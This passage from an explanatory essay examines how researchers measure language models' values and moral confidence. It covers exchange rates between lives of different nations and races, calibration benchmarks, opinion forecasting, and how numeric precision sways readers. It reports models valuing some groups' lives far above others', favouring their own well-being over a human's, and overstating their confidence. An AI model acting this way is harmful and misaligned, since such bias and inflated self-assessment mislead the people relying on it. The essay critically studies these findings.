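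An author of the paper replied that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world, and that spelling out the deaths describes different states, so the utilities should change somewhat. The author also rejected the malaria example because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses, so news of a terminal illness is little evidence about a country. This is a fair defense of the procedure, but it weakens the headline claim. If the original question measures how the model rates a piece of news with everything it implies, then "GPT-4o would trade 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life" misleadingly describes the result. A trade means that one group lives because the other dies, and the rate was far lower when the prompt made this explicit.

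The same author mentioned new results in which letting the model reason before answering changed the rates even more, bringing them much closer to 1, but gave no figures in the reply. The author compared the two sets of answers to people's fast and slow thinking and accepted that the models have no single utility function. Reasoning may let the model work out what it values, or it may only give the model time to recall that people are supposed to treat lives equally. In either case, users who get an answer after the model has reasoned will see the more equal values.

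Mazeika and colleagues did test whether their utilities held up under several other changes to the questions. They translated the questions into six languages besides English, altered the punctuation and spelling, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?", and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions. But as with people's ratings of dilemmas, the correlation can be high even when particular values change a lot. The outcomes on the main list range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so the correlation could stay high even if the much smaller gap between American and Japanese lives shrank by two thirds.

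### Letting the model call it a tie

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the national ranking depended on the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same eleven countries in both directions. One version of the question had a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The other had a four-point scale without a midpoint, so the model had to lean toward one country.

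GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale, which gave each country a score of exactly 0.50. On the four-point scale, it favored some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent preferences result largely from how researchers ask for them.

This shows that a forced choice can turn a stated tie into a ranking. It is less clear whether it refutes the exchange rates, because Khan and colleagues averaged the answers on their scales and did not estimate a ratio. If GPT-4o valued all lives equally and favored Japan only to break ties, it would still save 2 Americans over 1 Japanese person, and its exchange rate would be between 1 and 2. Tie-breaking alone could explain the 1.7 that the critic found after spelling out the deaths, but not the 6.2 or the 10. A better test of the larger rates would offer the neutral option and vary the numbers, for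 example by asking about 1 Japanese life and 5 American lives.

A model that chooses "No preference" may still be biased. People who discriminate when they hire also tend to tick "no preference" on a form. If the lack of a neutral option fully explained the results, the favored countries should vary at random once both orders are averaged. Something must push the answers in one direction, perhaps associations with the countries' names in the training text.

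Khan and colleagues found similar problems outside questions of life and death. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number of an option or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. Two researchers who used different formats could therefore conclude that the same model had the values of different cultures.

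They also tested a task that seems closer to a real decision. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models then judged 600 of these pairs. Four features of the task varied:

- *Comparison*: the models either compared the two letters or rated each one separately. This significantly changed the results for three of six cultural dimensions.
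- *Reasons*: the models either gave only a rating or explained themselves first. This also changed three of the six, and by far more than the switch between comparing and rating did.
- *Number of points*: the scale had four, five or six points. The effects were small, though significant for most dimensions.
- *Role*: the prompt told the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. This strongly affected three dimensions, including whether the models favored long-term or short-term thinking.

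Khan and colleagues say the roles should make no difference, but this is debatable because a coach might praise a bold letter that a manager would reject. The large effect of asking for reasons is harder to justify. If a model favors one kind of applicant when it gives only a rating and another kind when it explains itself, neither rating reliably shows which applicants it "really" prefers.

### Two names for the same people

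In October 2025 Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and found even more striking ratios. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving a white person from terminal illness was worth an eighth as much as saving a Black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's choices implied almost equal value for people in most racial groups, but only a twentieth as much for white people. Most models' choices favored women over men, by ratios from about 1.5 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to more than 4 to 1 for GPT-5 Mini. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested whose choices valued people roughly equally across race and sex.

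The immigration results best show what such numbers may be measuring. For Claude Haiku 4.5, "undocumented immigrants" had the highest value of all the groups in this test, and "illegal aliens" had the second lowest, above only officers of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. GPT-5's figures gave undocumented immigrants about the same value as legal ones, but implied that an illegal alien is worth about an eleventh as much. "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" are essentially the same people, so a model that was weighing lives should give them about the same value. At least part of these ratios must therefore reflect the connotations of the words. Hostile writers use "illegal alien" more often than sympathetic ones do, and the models may have learned to respond to that hostility.

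A person who says "illegal alien" may be thinking of a different kind of case, which might justify a small difference between the terms, but hardly a factor of eleven. The model may instead be reacting to how favorably people write about a group, which could also explain some of the other ratios. If so, its rate for a group measures tone at least as much as the worth of lives.

A similar doubt affects the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o is "selfish" because it values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The prompt called the model "you". In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, the critic who had re-run the national comparisons found that healthy years for "you" were worth much more than healthy years for "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant, which were worth much more than healthy years for an AI assistant described in the third person. The model evidently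 did not take the plain "you" to mean an AI, so its choice may show only how much human writers value the reader.

### Evidence of bias and evidence for a ratio

The criticisms weaken the exact ratios much more than the claim that the models are biased. To show bias, a researcher need only find that a model chooses one group more often than another when both have the same number of people, with the options in either order and under several reasonable wordings. GPT-4o still ranked the United States below Japan and Nigeria after the critic reworded the prompt, and a range of newer models disfavored white people and men in forced choices. A hospital that let such a model make snap decisions about patients would have good reason to worry even if the true ratio was 1.5 rather than 15.

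To support an exact ratio, the researcher would also need to show that the choices switch at a fairly sharp point, that this point does not move when the wording changes, and that the label used for the people doesn't matter. The published rates do poorly on all three. For American and Japanese lives, the three available estimates for GPT-4o range from 1.7 to 10. A defensible summary would be that GPT-4o, when forced to choose without reasoning, favored Japanese lives over American ones by a factor that depended heavily on the question and was below 2 when the deaths were explicit in the question. Rounding "roughly 10" further would not remove its spurious precision, because even its order of magnitude depends on the wording.

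The Center for AI Safety, where most of the paper's authors work, later made a weaker claim in its 2026 *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which ranked people, companies and countries by how often newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, chose them in head-to-head comparisons. The dashboard reports Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, with confidence intervals. A difference of 400 Elo points means that the model would choose the higher-ranked option about ten times for every time it chose the lower one. It doesn't mean that the model values the higher-ranked option ten times as much, because a model could choose an option every time even if it values it only slightly more.

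The dashboard also gives a separate ranking for each question, such as which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing, or whose growing influence it would welcome. Readers can therefore see which standard a score is based on and whether the ranking changes with it. Two of the old problems remain. First, the models have to choose, and the scoring drops any refusals, so the ranking for a model that declined most comparisons would be based on the few it answered. Second, the tests switch off extended thinking and request only a brief reason, although the earlier exchange rates reportedly moved toward equality when a model could reason.

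### Whether the utilities predict behavior

The strongest evidence for the fitted utilities is that they predict choices. In the later conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices between pairs that the fitting had not used, compared with 50.3% when they applied the same procedure to random answers. GPT-4o also rarely contradicted itself by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The published figures imply that it did so in about 2.5% of the triples tested, compared with about a third for random answers.

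But the held-out choices had the same format as the ones used for fitting. Similarly, a person's answers to some items on a questionnaire can predict their answers to the rest without predicting much about how they act. The 92% is also an average over many kinds of outcome, including easy comparisons such as the one between winning money and a global catastrophe. A set of utilities could predict nearly all of the easy choices correctly whether it put the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives at 2 or at 10.

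In another test in the paper, the researchers trained simple predictors, called linear probes, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it read a description of the outcome. The probes did little better than chance for a small Llama model, but for the largest one they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. The larger models' internal activity therefore does contain information about which outcomes they will choose. That information could still reflect only how pleasant a description sounds in general, as the results for "illegal aliens" would lead us to suspect.

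The other test used open questions. The researchers asked, for instance, which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the painting with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the utilities still failed to predict the model's first choice in up to 40% of cases. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, named the highest-utility option 36.6% of the time.

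Critics objected that no painting was in danger and that the model could presumably detect this. A person who says at dinner which painting they would rescue might act differently in a real fire. An author replied that a model's words are its actions, so free-text answers are a reasonable place to start. This is partly right, since an assistant that gives moral advice acts entirely through words. But the advice usually comes in a long conversation about a particular case, whose details could matter more than the small rewording that reduced the exchange rates. The museum test doesn't show that a model's utilities for human lives would predict the advice it gives a doctor.

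Other researchers looked for stable trade-offs and found few. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) presented models with trade-offs designed for AI systems and sorted their behavior into four patterns: adaptive, threshold-based, weak trade-off and no trade-off. Coherent preferences were rare, and the paper concludes that there is limited evidence that current systems have unified preferences. A model can rank hundreds of short descriptions consistently and still fail to trade one good against another systematically, so this result does not directly contradict the 92%. But an exchange rate requires systematic trade-offs, not just consistent rankings.

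Even a good score on one value may not predict a model's other values. Khan and colleagues had models complete a standard survey of six cultural dimensions on behalf of 65 countries, grouped the countries by the models' answers, and tested whether one or two dimensions gave the same groups as all six. The match was close to chance. The same was true of people's own answers, so the problem isn't specific to language models. Still, nobody should infer a model's view of animal welfare or punishment from its score on national favoritism.

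### Model scores next to people's

It would help to know whether people produce similar exchange rates when they face the same forced choices. Many people care more about their compatriots, and some would surely favor one side if a form allowed no tie. Mazeika and colleagues' comparisons don't answer this question because they used simulated humans. They compared the models' political values with those of American politicians simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. They also trained a smaller model to match a "citizen assembly", in which the same Llama model played six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from census data. Training raised the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can change a model's utilities quite easily, but agreement with a simulated public is not evidence that a model agrees with real people.

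Khan and colleagues prompted models to respond as people from each of 15 countries would, then measured how far the responses were from real people's answers. With a standard prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between the people of two different countries. Using software to optimize the prompt reduced this to 1.94. Even then, people's answers were on average closer to those of people in another country than to the models' imitations of them.

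Part of that gap may come from comparing a single answer with an average. A country's figure averages many people's answers, so it tends to fall toward the middle of the scale. A model that has to pick one of four options can't answer 2.6, so it will look more extreme than a country with that average, even if it picks the most common answer there. The gap would be more informative if the researchers had compared the full spread of the model's answers with the full spread of the country's. It is still a serious problem for anyone who uses a single model score to predict public opinion.

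Asking several models doesn't supply the missing variety. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the main reason. Suppose someone asks five leading chatbots how wrong it is to eat meat and gets 6.6, 6.7, 6.8, 6.9 and 7.0. If the scores were independent judgments, the average of 6.8 would have a standard error of only 0.07. But if the models learned from much the same text, they may share the same errors, and their close agreement would then be better evidence of their common training than of how wrong it is to eat meat.

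## Stated confidence when there is no agreed answer

Someone deciding how far to trust a chatbot's score of 6.8 could ask the chatbot how sure it is. On factual questions, researchers can compare its stated confidence with how often it is right, and they have found that confidence informative but often too high. A contested moral question has no agreed answer to check against, and it isn't clear what "80% sure" means there.

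### How researchers score confidence

Researchers usually get a stated confidence by asking the model for it along with the answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed each of 200 multiple-choice questions with a request for the probability that the answer was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The method dates from 2022, when two teams showed that language models can report fairly well-calibrated confidence if the prompt is right.

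The researchers graded the replies with the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 article on weather forecasting:

Brier score = the mean of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one answer, which is right, and 60% sure of another, which is wrong. Its score is

((0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = (0.01 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 0.185

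This is hardly better than guessing at random among four options and saying 25% each time, which scores 0.1875 on average.

A model can't improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating its confidence. If it gets 70% of some kind of question right, its expected score is 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%. But the score depends on knowledge as well as calibration. The model that states 70% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, while one that is always certain and always right would score 0. Researchers therefore often report a calibration error too. They group the answers by stated confidence and measure how far each group's average confidence is from the share of its answers that were correct.

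Both measures need an outcome for every answer. If a model gives an 80% probability that eating meat is wrong, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if eating meat is wrong and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it isn't. The second score is sixteen times worse, and we have no agreed test for deciding which to record.

### Confidence on factual questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models through their questions three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence would have done, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it answered 55% of the questions correctly. It was often wrong while claiming 80% confidence or more.

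A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on April 1, 2026. The better models treated their answers as guesses and gave 25% confidence. This was slightly too low, since they were right more than a quarter of the time, presumably because some options were likelier than others. Stating low confidence about the kiosk is a good sign, but that question differs from contested moral ones because anyone who was there that day could have seen the color, and there is no comparable way to check an answer about the ethics of meat.

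Other models have been overconfident. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions, including trivia, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct.

One set, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. For a margin of 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%. People show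 the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Confidence falls less than it should as a task gets harder, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval their stated confidence tracked the actual probability closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models also rounded less, giving a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of cases, compared with 91.4% for the others. Michael and colleagues regard rounding as a flaw in this way of measuring uncertainty, but rounding suits models whose confidence is off by 10 to 25 points, because a reader would learn nothing more from 83% than from 85%.

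Stated confidence also depends on whether an answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six openly downloadable models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence in the same answer was on average 18 percentage points higher when it appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. When the models instead chose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the average difference was 27 points.

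Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is, which improved calibration in their tests. But they asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Their main finding, that models report more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own, doesn't depend on this. A chatbot that has just told a user that eating meat is wrong will probably report more confidence in that verdict than if the user had proposed it, even though the moral question is the same.

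### Confidence and commitment

A model's stated confidence may not be an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". The model did not know about the second stage when it stated its confidence.

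Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One measure was how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% by chance). When the models stated confidence as a number, this happened in only 51 to 68% of cases. The stated numbers were typically 20 percentage points better at separating answers the model would later commit to from those it would withhold than at separating right from wrong answers. Probabilities computed from the model's answer tokens separated right from wrong answers in 62 to 80% of cases, and were typically only about 2 points better at predicting commitment. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap for stated confidence.

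Some of this could happen even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its imperfect estimate of being right is below 60%, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly but its accuracy only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. The rest still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of correctness, although it relies on the token probabilities capturing most of the information the model has about whether it is right.

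Kumaran also looked inside two of the models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Earlier work had found an internal signal behind stated confidence. This signal predicted whether the model would later commit to an answer, even before any prompt had raised the question of committing. In Gemma 4, artificially changing activity related to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. The signal may therefore largely reflect the model's readiness to stand by an answer.

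Researchers can use an answer key to distinguish how readily a model gives a factual answer from whether that answer is correct. They have no such key for contested moral questions, so when a model says it is "80% sure that eating meat is wrong", the figure may reflect only a fairly strong tendency to stick with the answer "wrong".

### Three meanings of "80% sure"

When a model says it is 80% confident that eating meat is wrong, the figure, like a score of 6.8, can mean several things. It could be the probability the model assigns to eating meat really being wrong. It could also be a forecast that 80% of people would agree that it is wrong, or that the model itself would answer "wrong" in 80% of fresh conversations.

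The share of people who hold a moral view can differ widely from the share of runs in which a model gives that view. Suppose 55% of 1,000 people surveyed agree that eating meat is wrong, while the model answers "wrong" in 19 of 20 runs, or 95%.

| Meaning of "80%" | What to compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that eating meat is wrong | No accepted test | Unknown |
| The share of people who agree | 55% of those surveyed | 25 points too high |
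| The share of runs in which the model says "wrong" | 95% of runs | 15 points too low |

No single number could be an accurate forecast of both the survey result and the model's own behavior, because the two are 40 points apart. If a developer trained the model to match the survey, its stated confidence would become a worse guide to its behavior.

The 25-point error is also much better established than the 15-point one. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, but twenty runs are too few for similar precision. A model that outputs "wrong" 80% of the time in the long run still has about a 7% chance of doing so in at least 19 of 20 runs.

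The Brier score works for the second meaning if each respondent counts as one outcome, with 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing. The model's 80% then scores 0.55 × 0.04 + 0.45 × 0.64 = 0.31, and the best possible forecast, 55%, scores about 0.25. If the majority's view were treated as the correct answer, the outcome would always be 1, and a model would get a perfect score with a stated confidence of 100% on a question that 45% of people answer the other way. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of how group opinion affects people's verdicts, warns against treating either popularity or certainty as a sign of moral correctness.

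Models answer differently when the question makes clear whether it is about what is right or what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) described someone who witnesses a crime and recognizes the culprit, who ranged from a stranger to a family member. It asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it?". Across the situations, the typical model said more than 90% of the time that reporting was right, and its answers about what it would do itself were similar. It predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. For a best friend caught burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right and that people don't do it. Those two answers are consistent, but a single "80%" about reporting could refer to either.

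### Whether a credence can be tested

Most people would hear the first meaning in "I'm 80% sure that it's wrong", and someone who wants to weigh moral theories by their probability needs this kind of number. But researchers can't score it. Good calibration on plain moral questions, such as whether torturing a child for amusement is wrong, would be weak evidence of good calibration on contested ones. In the LifeEval results, the same models were underconfident on easy versions of a single task and overconfident on hard versions.

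Researchers can also check whether a model's answers contradict each other. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for self-consistency, and point out that comparing related answers often requires no outside source of truth. A model that is 80% sure eating meat is wrong should be 20% sure that it isn't. Its confidence should also stay the same if the question is reworded or if the verdict comes from the user.

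A model that fails these tests has a fault we can identify without settling any moral question. If it gives 80% to "eating meat is wrong" and 60% to "eating meat is not wrong", at least one of the numbers is too high. But passing the tests proves little, because a model that gives 50% to every moral question, including the one about torture, never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues want to combine consistency with training on correct answers to prevent trivial solutions like this.

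### Uncertainty measured from repeated choices

The best-known early study of moral uncertainty in language models inferred certainty from the models' choices instead of asking them how sure they were. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) summarizes this 2023 survey, in which Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models about 1,400 scenarios with two possible actions each. Half were clear, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and half were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die. The researchers put each question in three forms, listed the actions in both orders, and estimated how likely each model was to choose each action. They counted a model as certain if it reliably chose the same one.

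In the clear scenarios, most models chose the common-sense action. In the ambiguous ones, most chose each action about half the time, but four large commercial models strongly favored one action and tended to agree on which. Shi and Scherrer suggest that training on human preferences may have led these models to favor one action strongly even where common sense gives no obvious answer.

This certainty matches the third meaning of "80% sure", except that the researchers measured it instead of asking the model to predict it. A model that splits its choices evenly may have no strong opinion, or it may not have understood the question. The researchers tried to tell these cases apart by checking whether the model's answers also changed with the form of the question.

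Newer models are more decisive. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models about 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, 60 times each. In each scenario, one action breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". The median chance of choosing that action was below 50% for 19 of the models, and newer models from most companies tended to be below 25%. These dilemmas have not become clearer since 2023, so the models' added certainty must come from how companies build and train them.

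It also doesn't come from closer agreement with people. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios and classified each result as for breaking the rule, against it, or divided. Among the models they list, GPT-4o mini matched the people most closely, with the same classification in 13 of the 20 scenarios.

### Forecasting what people think

Asking a model the same question many times is a poor way to estimate how divided people are. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum, with about 32 human verdicts on each. They asked ten models for the same number of verdicts and compared the shares of human and model verdicts that found the behavior acceptable. The GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well where nearly everyone agreed, but were off by about 34 points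 where people split evenly, because they often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable".

Some of that gap is sampling noise, since two groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average. But a model that always gave the same verdict would be off by 50 points when people were evenly split, and the GPT models were closer to that than to matching people's answers. Mixing the answers of all ten models reduced the average error only from 25 to 22 points. Prompting a model to answer as people of various ages and genders didn't help.

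The models in that study gave their own verdicts rather than predicting other people's. Asking directly for a forecast works much better. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, used 84 policy questions, on subjects from abortion to foreign relations, from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, GPT-4o mini either answered 20 times as a member of the group or predicted the whole distribution of the group's answers at once.

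The single forecast was closer than role-play to the real distribution in 77% of cases. In role-play, the model often gave the same answer all 20 times, so its answers were far too uniform. The forecasts were slightly too spread out, but this error was only a tenth as large. Role-play was closer in some cases where a group was nearly unanimous. The survey results were public before the model's training data ended, so that data may have included some of them, although Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that it included the figures for each group.

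Token probabilities have the same problem as role-play. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that these probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than people's opinions are, so it asks models to write out a percentage for every option. A model can evidently answer "wrong" nearly every time and still predict that many people would disagree.

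AI models can forecast average opinion very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 555 Americans rated how appropriate a behavior is in a given place, such as crying on a bus, from 0 to 9. Each of the 555 combinations of behavior and place received about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5 then estimated the average American rating for each combination, and its estimates were closer to the real averages than any participant's ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each closer than at least 96% of participants.

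The comparison favors the models, because they predicted the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared norm. That is plausible for crying on a bus but less so for eating meat, where people know that others disagree and may not care what the average is. The models also made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, when the human average was 7.72.

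The prompt asked GPT-4.5 for estimates with up to two decimals, but the decimals added almost no predictive value. The estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages, and for 88% after the researchers rounded them to whole numbers. The human averages typically had a standard error of 0.32, so the researchers couldn't tell whether 6.43 was a better forecast than 6.41.

A forecast of opinion also needs to specify a population and a date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to predict how people in 40 countries answered ten questions from the World Values Survey. The questions covered subjects including religion, obedience, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. The researchers combined the answers into a position for each country on a two-dimensional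 map of values. The models' positions were off by 0.15 to 0.24 units on average, on a map where the typical country is 0.40 units from the center. The largest errors were mainly in East and Southeast Asia. Because the map uses only national averages, the study doesn't show whether the models predicted the disagreement within each country.

The models' answers were out of date for many countries. On average, the survey that best matched a model's answers was 4.5 years (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 7 years (Claude Opus 4.8) older than the country's latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt made almost no difference. In the ten countries whose values had moved in a clear direction, the models typically captured only 45 to 68% of the movement. If a model estimates that 55% of a country's people think something is wrong, that may be a fair estimate for several years earlier, but it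 could be well off by now if opinion there is changing fast.

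## How numbers change readers' judgments and choices

A poorly supported moral score, such as 6.8, does little harm if readers ignore it. Most of the experiments relevant to whether they would ignore it are about prices, distances and hotel rooms. A few are about moral advice from chatbots, but the chatbots gave that advice in words rather than numbers.

### Precision as a sign of confidence

*Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) retells a story in which an expedition measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002 so that nobody would think the figure was rounded. The extra two feet made the reported height less accurate, but gave readers a better idea of how carefully the team had measured.

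Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) ran two experiments on how people react to precise numbers. In the first, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates read other people's answers to ten questions and estimated how confident each person had been. They judged someone who answered "2,611 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 people guessed prices in a game with suggestions from an audience. In later rounds, they preferred to take advice from audience members who had suggested figures like $63 rather than figures like $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans could exploit this trust in precise numbers to create an illusion of expertise.

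Treating precision as a sign of confidence usually makes sense, because people tend to give more precise figures when they are more certain. It makes much less sense with a language model, whose decimals can come from averaging or from a tendency to produce certain numbers. Oppenheimer also pointed out that a more specific answer is more likely to be wrong, and that people may distrust a confident source after catching a mistake. But readers have no way to catch the mistake on a contested moral question.

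People also follow more precise advice more closely. Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested this prediction on 195 people, along with the prediction that very precise advice backfires because it looks absurd. The results supported the first prediction, although not every increase in precision made a difference. People who thought the advice was of higher quality followed it more, which seemed to explain the effect of precision. That explanation is less certain than the effect itself because the experiment didn't manipulate perceived quality directly.

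Excessive precision may still put some readers off. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may take a precise probability as a sign of expertise unless the precision seems unwarranted. Someone who doubts that anyone could measure wrongness to a tenth of a point might therefore discount a score of 6.8. None of these experiments used moral scores, so they don't show how many readers would have that doubt.

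### Whether a chatbot counts as a speaker

One small experiment suggests that precision might not matter when the number comes from a machine. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as they need and no more. If a friend reports that a marathon winner finished in 2 hours, 48 minutes and 2.92 seconds, the listener infers that the hundredths must matter. In a pilot study, 82% of 45 people thought this report suggested a close race more than one giving only hours and minutes did.

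In the main experiment, 112 people estimated what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed that the retailer's cost was $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. When the price came from a computer program that supposedly averaged the prices at three stores, precision made no real difference, with guesses $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one.

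Precision also had to be relevant to the judgment to affect it. Zhang and Schwarz told 104 people that the basketball player LeBron James, who ranked fifth in the league, made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Those given the precise figure guessed an average of 47.3% for the player ranked eighth, compared with 41.0% among those given the round figure. The precise figure made no significant difference to guesses for the player ranked 108th, whose performance has little to do with a difference of 0.2 percentage points near the top of the ranking.

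People ignored the program's cents, but they may not ignore a chatbot's decimals. The program differed from the retailer in two ways. It wasn't human, and it got its number by averaging three prices. Such an average often has odd cents whether or not anyone means anything by them, so a reader learns nothing from their presence. A chatbot writes in sentences and answers follow-up questions, so a user could easily assume that it had a reason for giving 6.8 instead of 7. The experiment can't show which of the two differences mattered, and it had only about 28 people in each of its four groups.

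Later work gives some reason to think that precision does matter when an AI supplies the number. Across five studies in *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021), consumers rated information from an AI more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when its numbers were precise, apparently because they trusted it more. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, people gave advice about the same weight whether the researchers described the adviser as a human or a computer. It is still unclear whether users treat a chatbot's moral score as a remark or as a calculation, and this may vary between users.

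Rounding would not make a number harmless in either case. Zhang and Schwarz also asked some people about the 108th-ranked player without telling them anything about James, and these people guessed 42% on average. Those who had read James's figure guessed 34.0% if it was round and 32.5% if it was precise. Reading the figure lowered people's guesses, and the decimal made no difference. Similarly, a reader who ignores the difference between 6.8 and 7 may still be influenced by the 7.

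### Giving one side of a choice a number

Numbers can also distort a choice when only some of the considerations have them. In *Does counting change what counts?* (2024), Linda Chang, Kirgios and colleagues asked 1,000 people to choose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, and Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. One group saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, and 33.0% of them chose the Luxe. The other group saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and 51.6% of them chose the Luxe. Changing which attribute was shown as a number moved the majority from the Milton to the Luxe, though only narrowly.

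Chang and colleagues use the term "quantification fixation" for people's tendency to favor whichever option is better on the attribute that has a number. They ran 21 preregistered experiments, eight in the main text with 9,303 participants and 13 in the supplement with 13,936. Twenty showed the effect, and the other tested a rival explanation for it.

Four cash symbols might look like less money than $400, so in a second experiment participants saw exactly what each phrase meant, such as "Almost certain = 95%" and "Likely = 70%". The 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the company. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying.

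| What participants saw as numbers | Share who chose the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Both chances | 27.9% |
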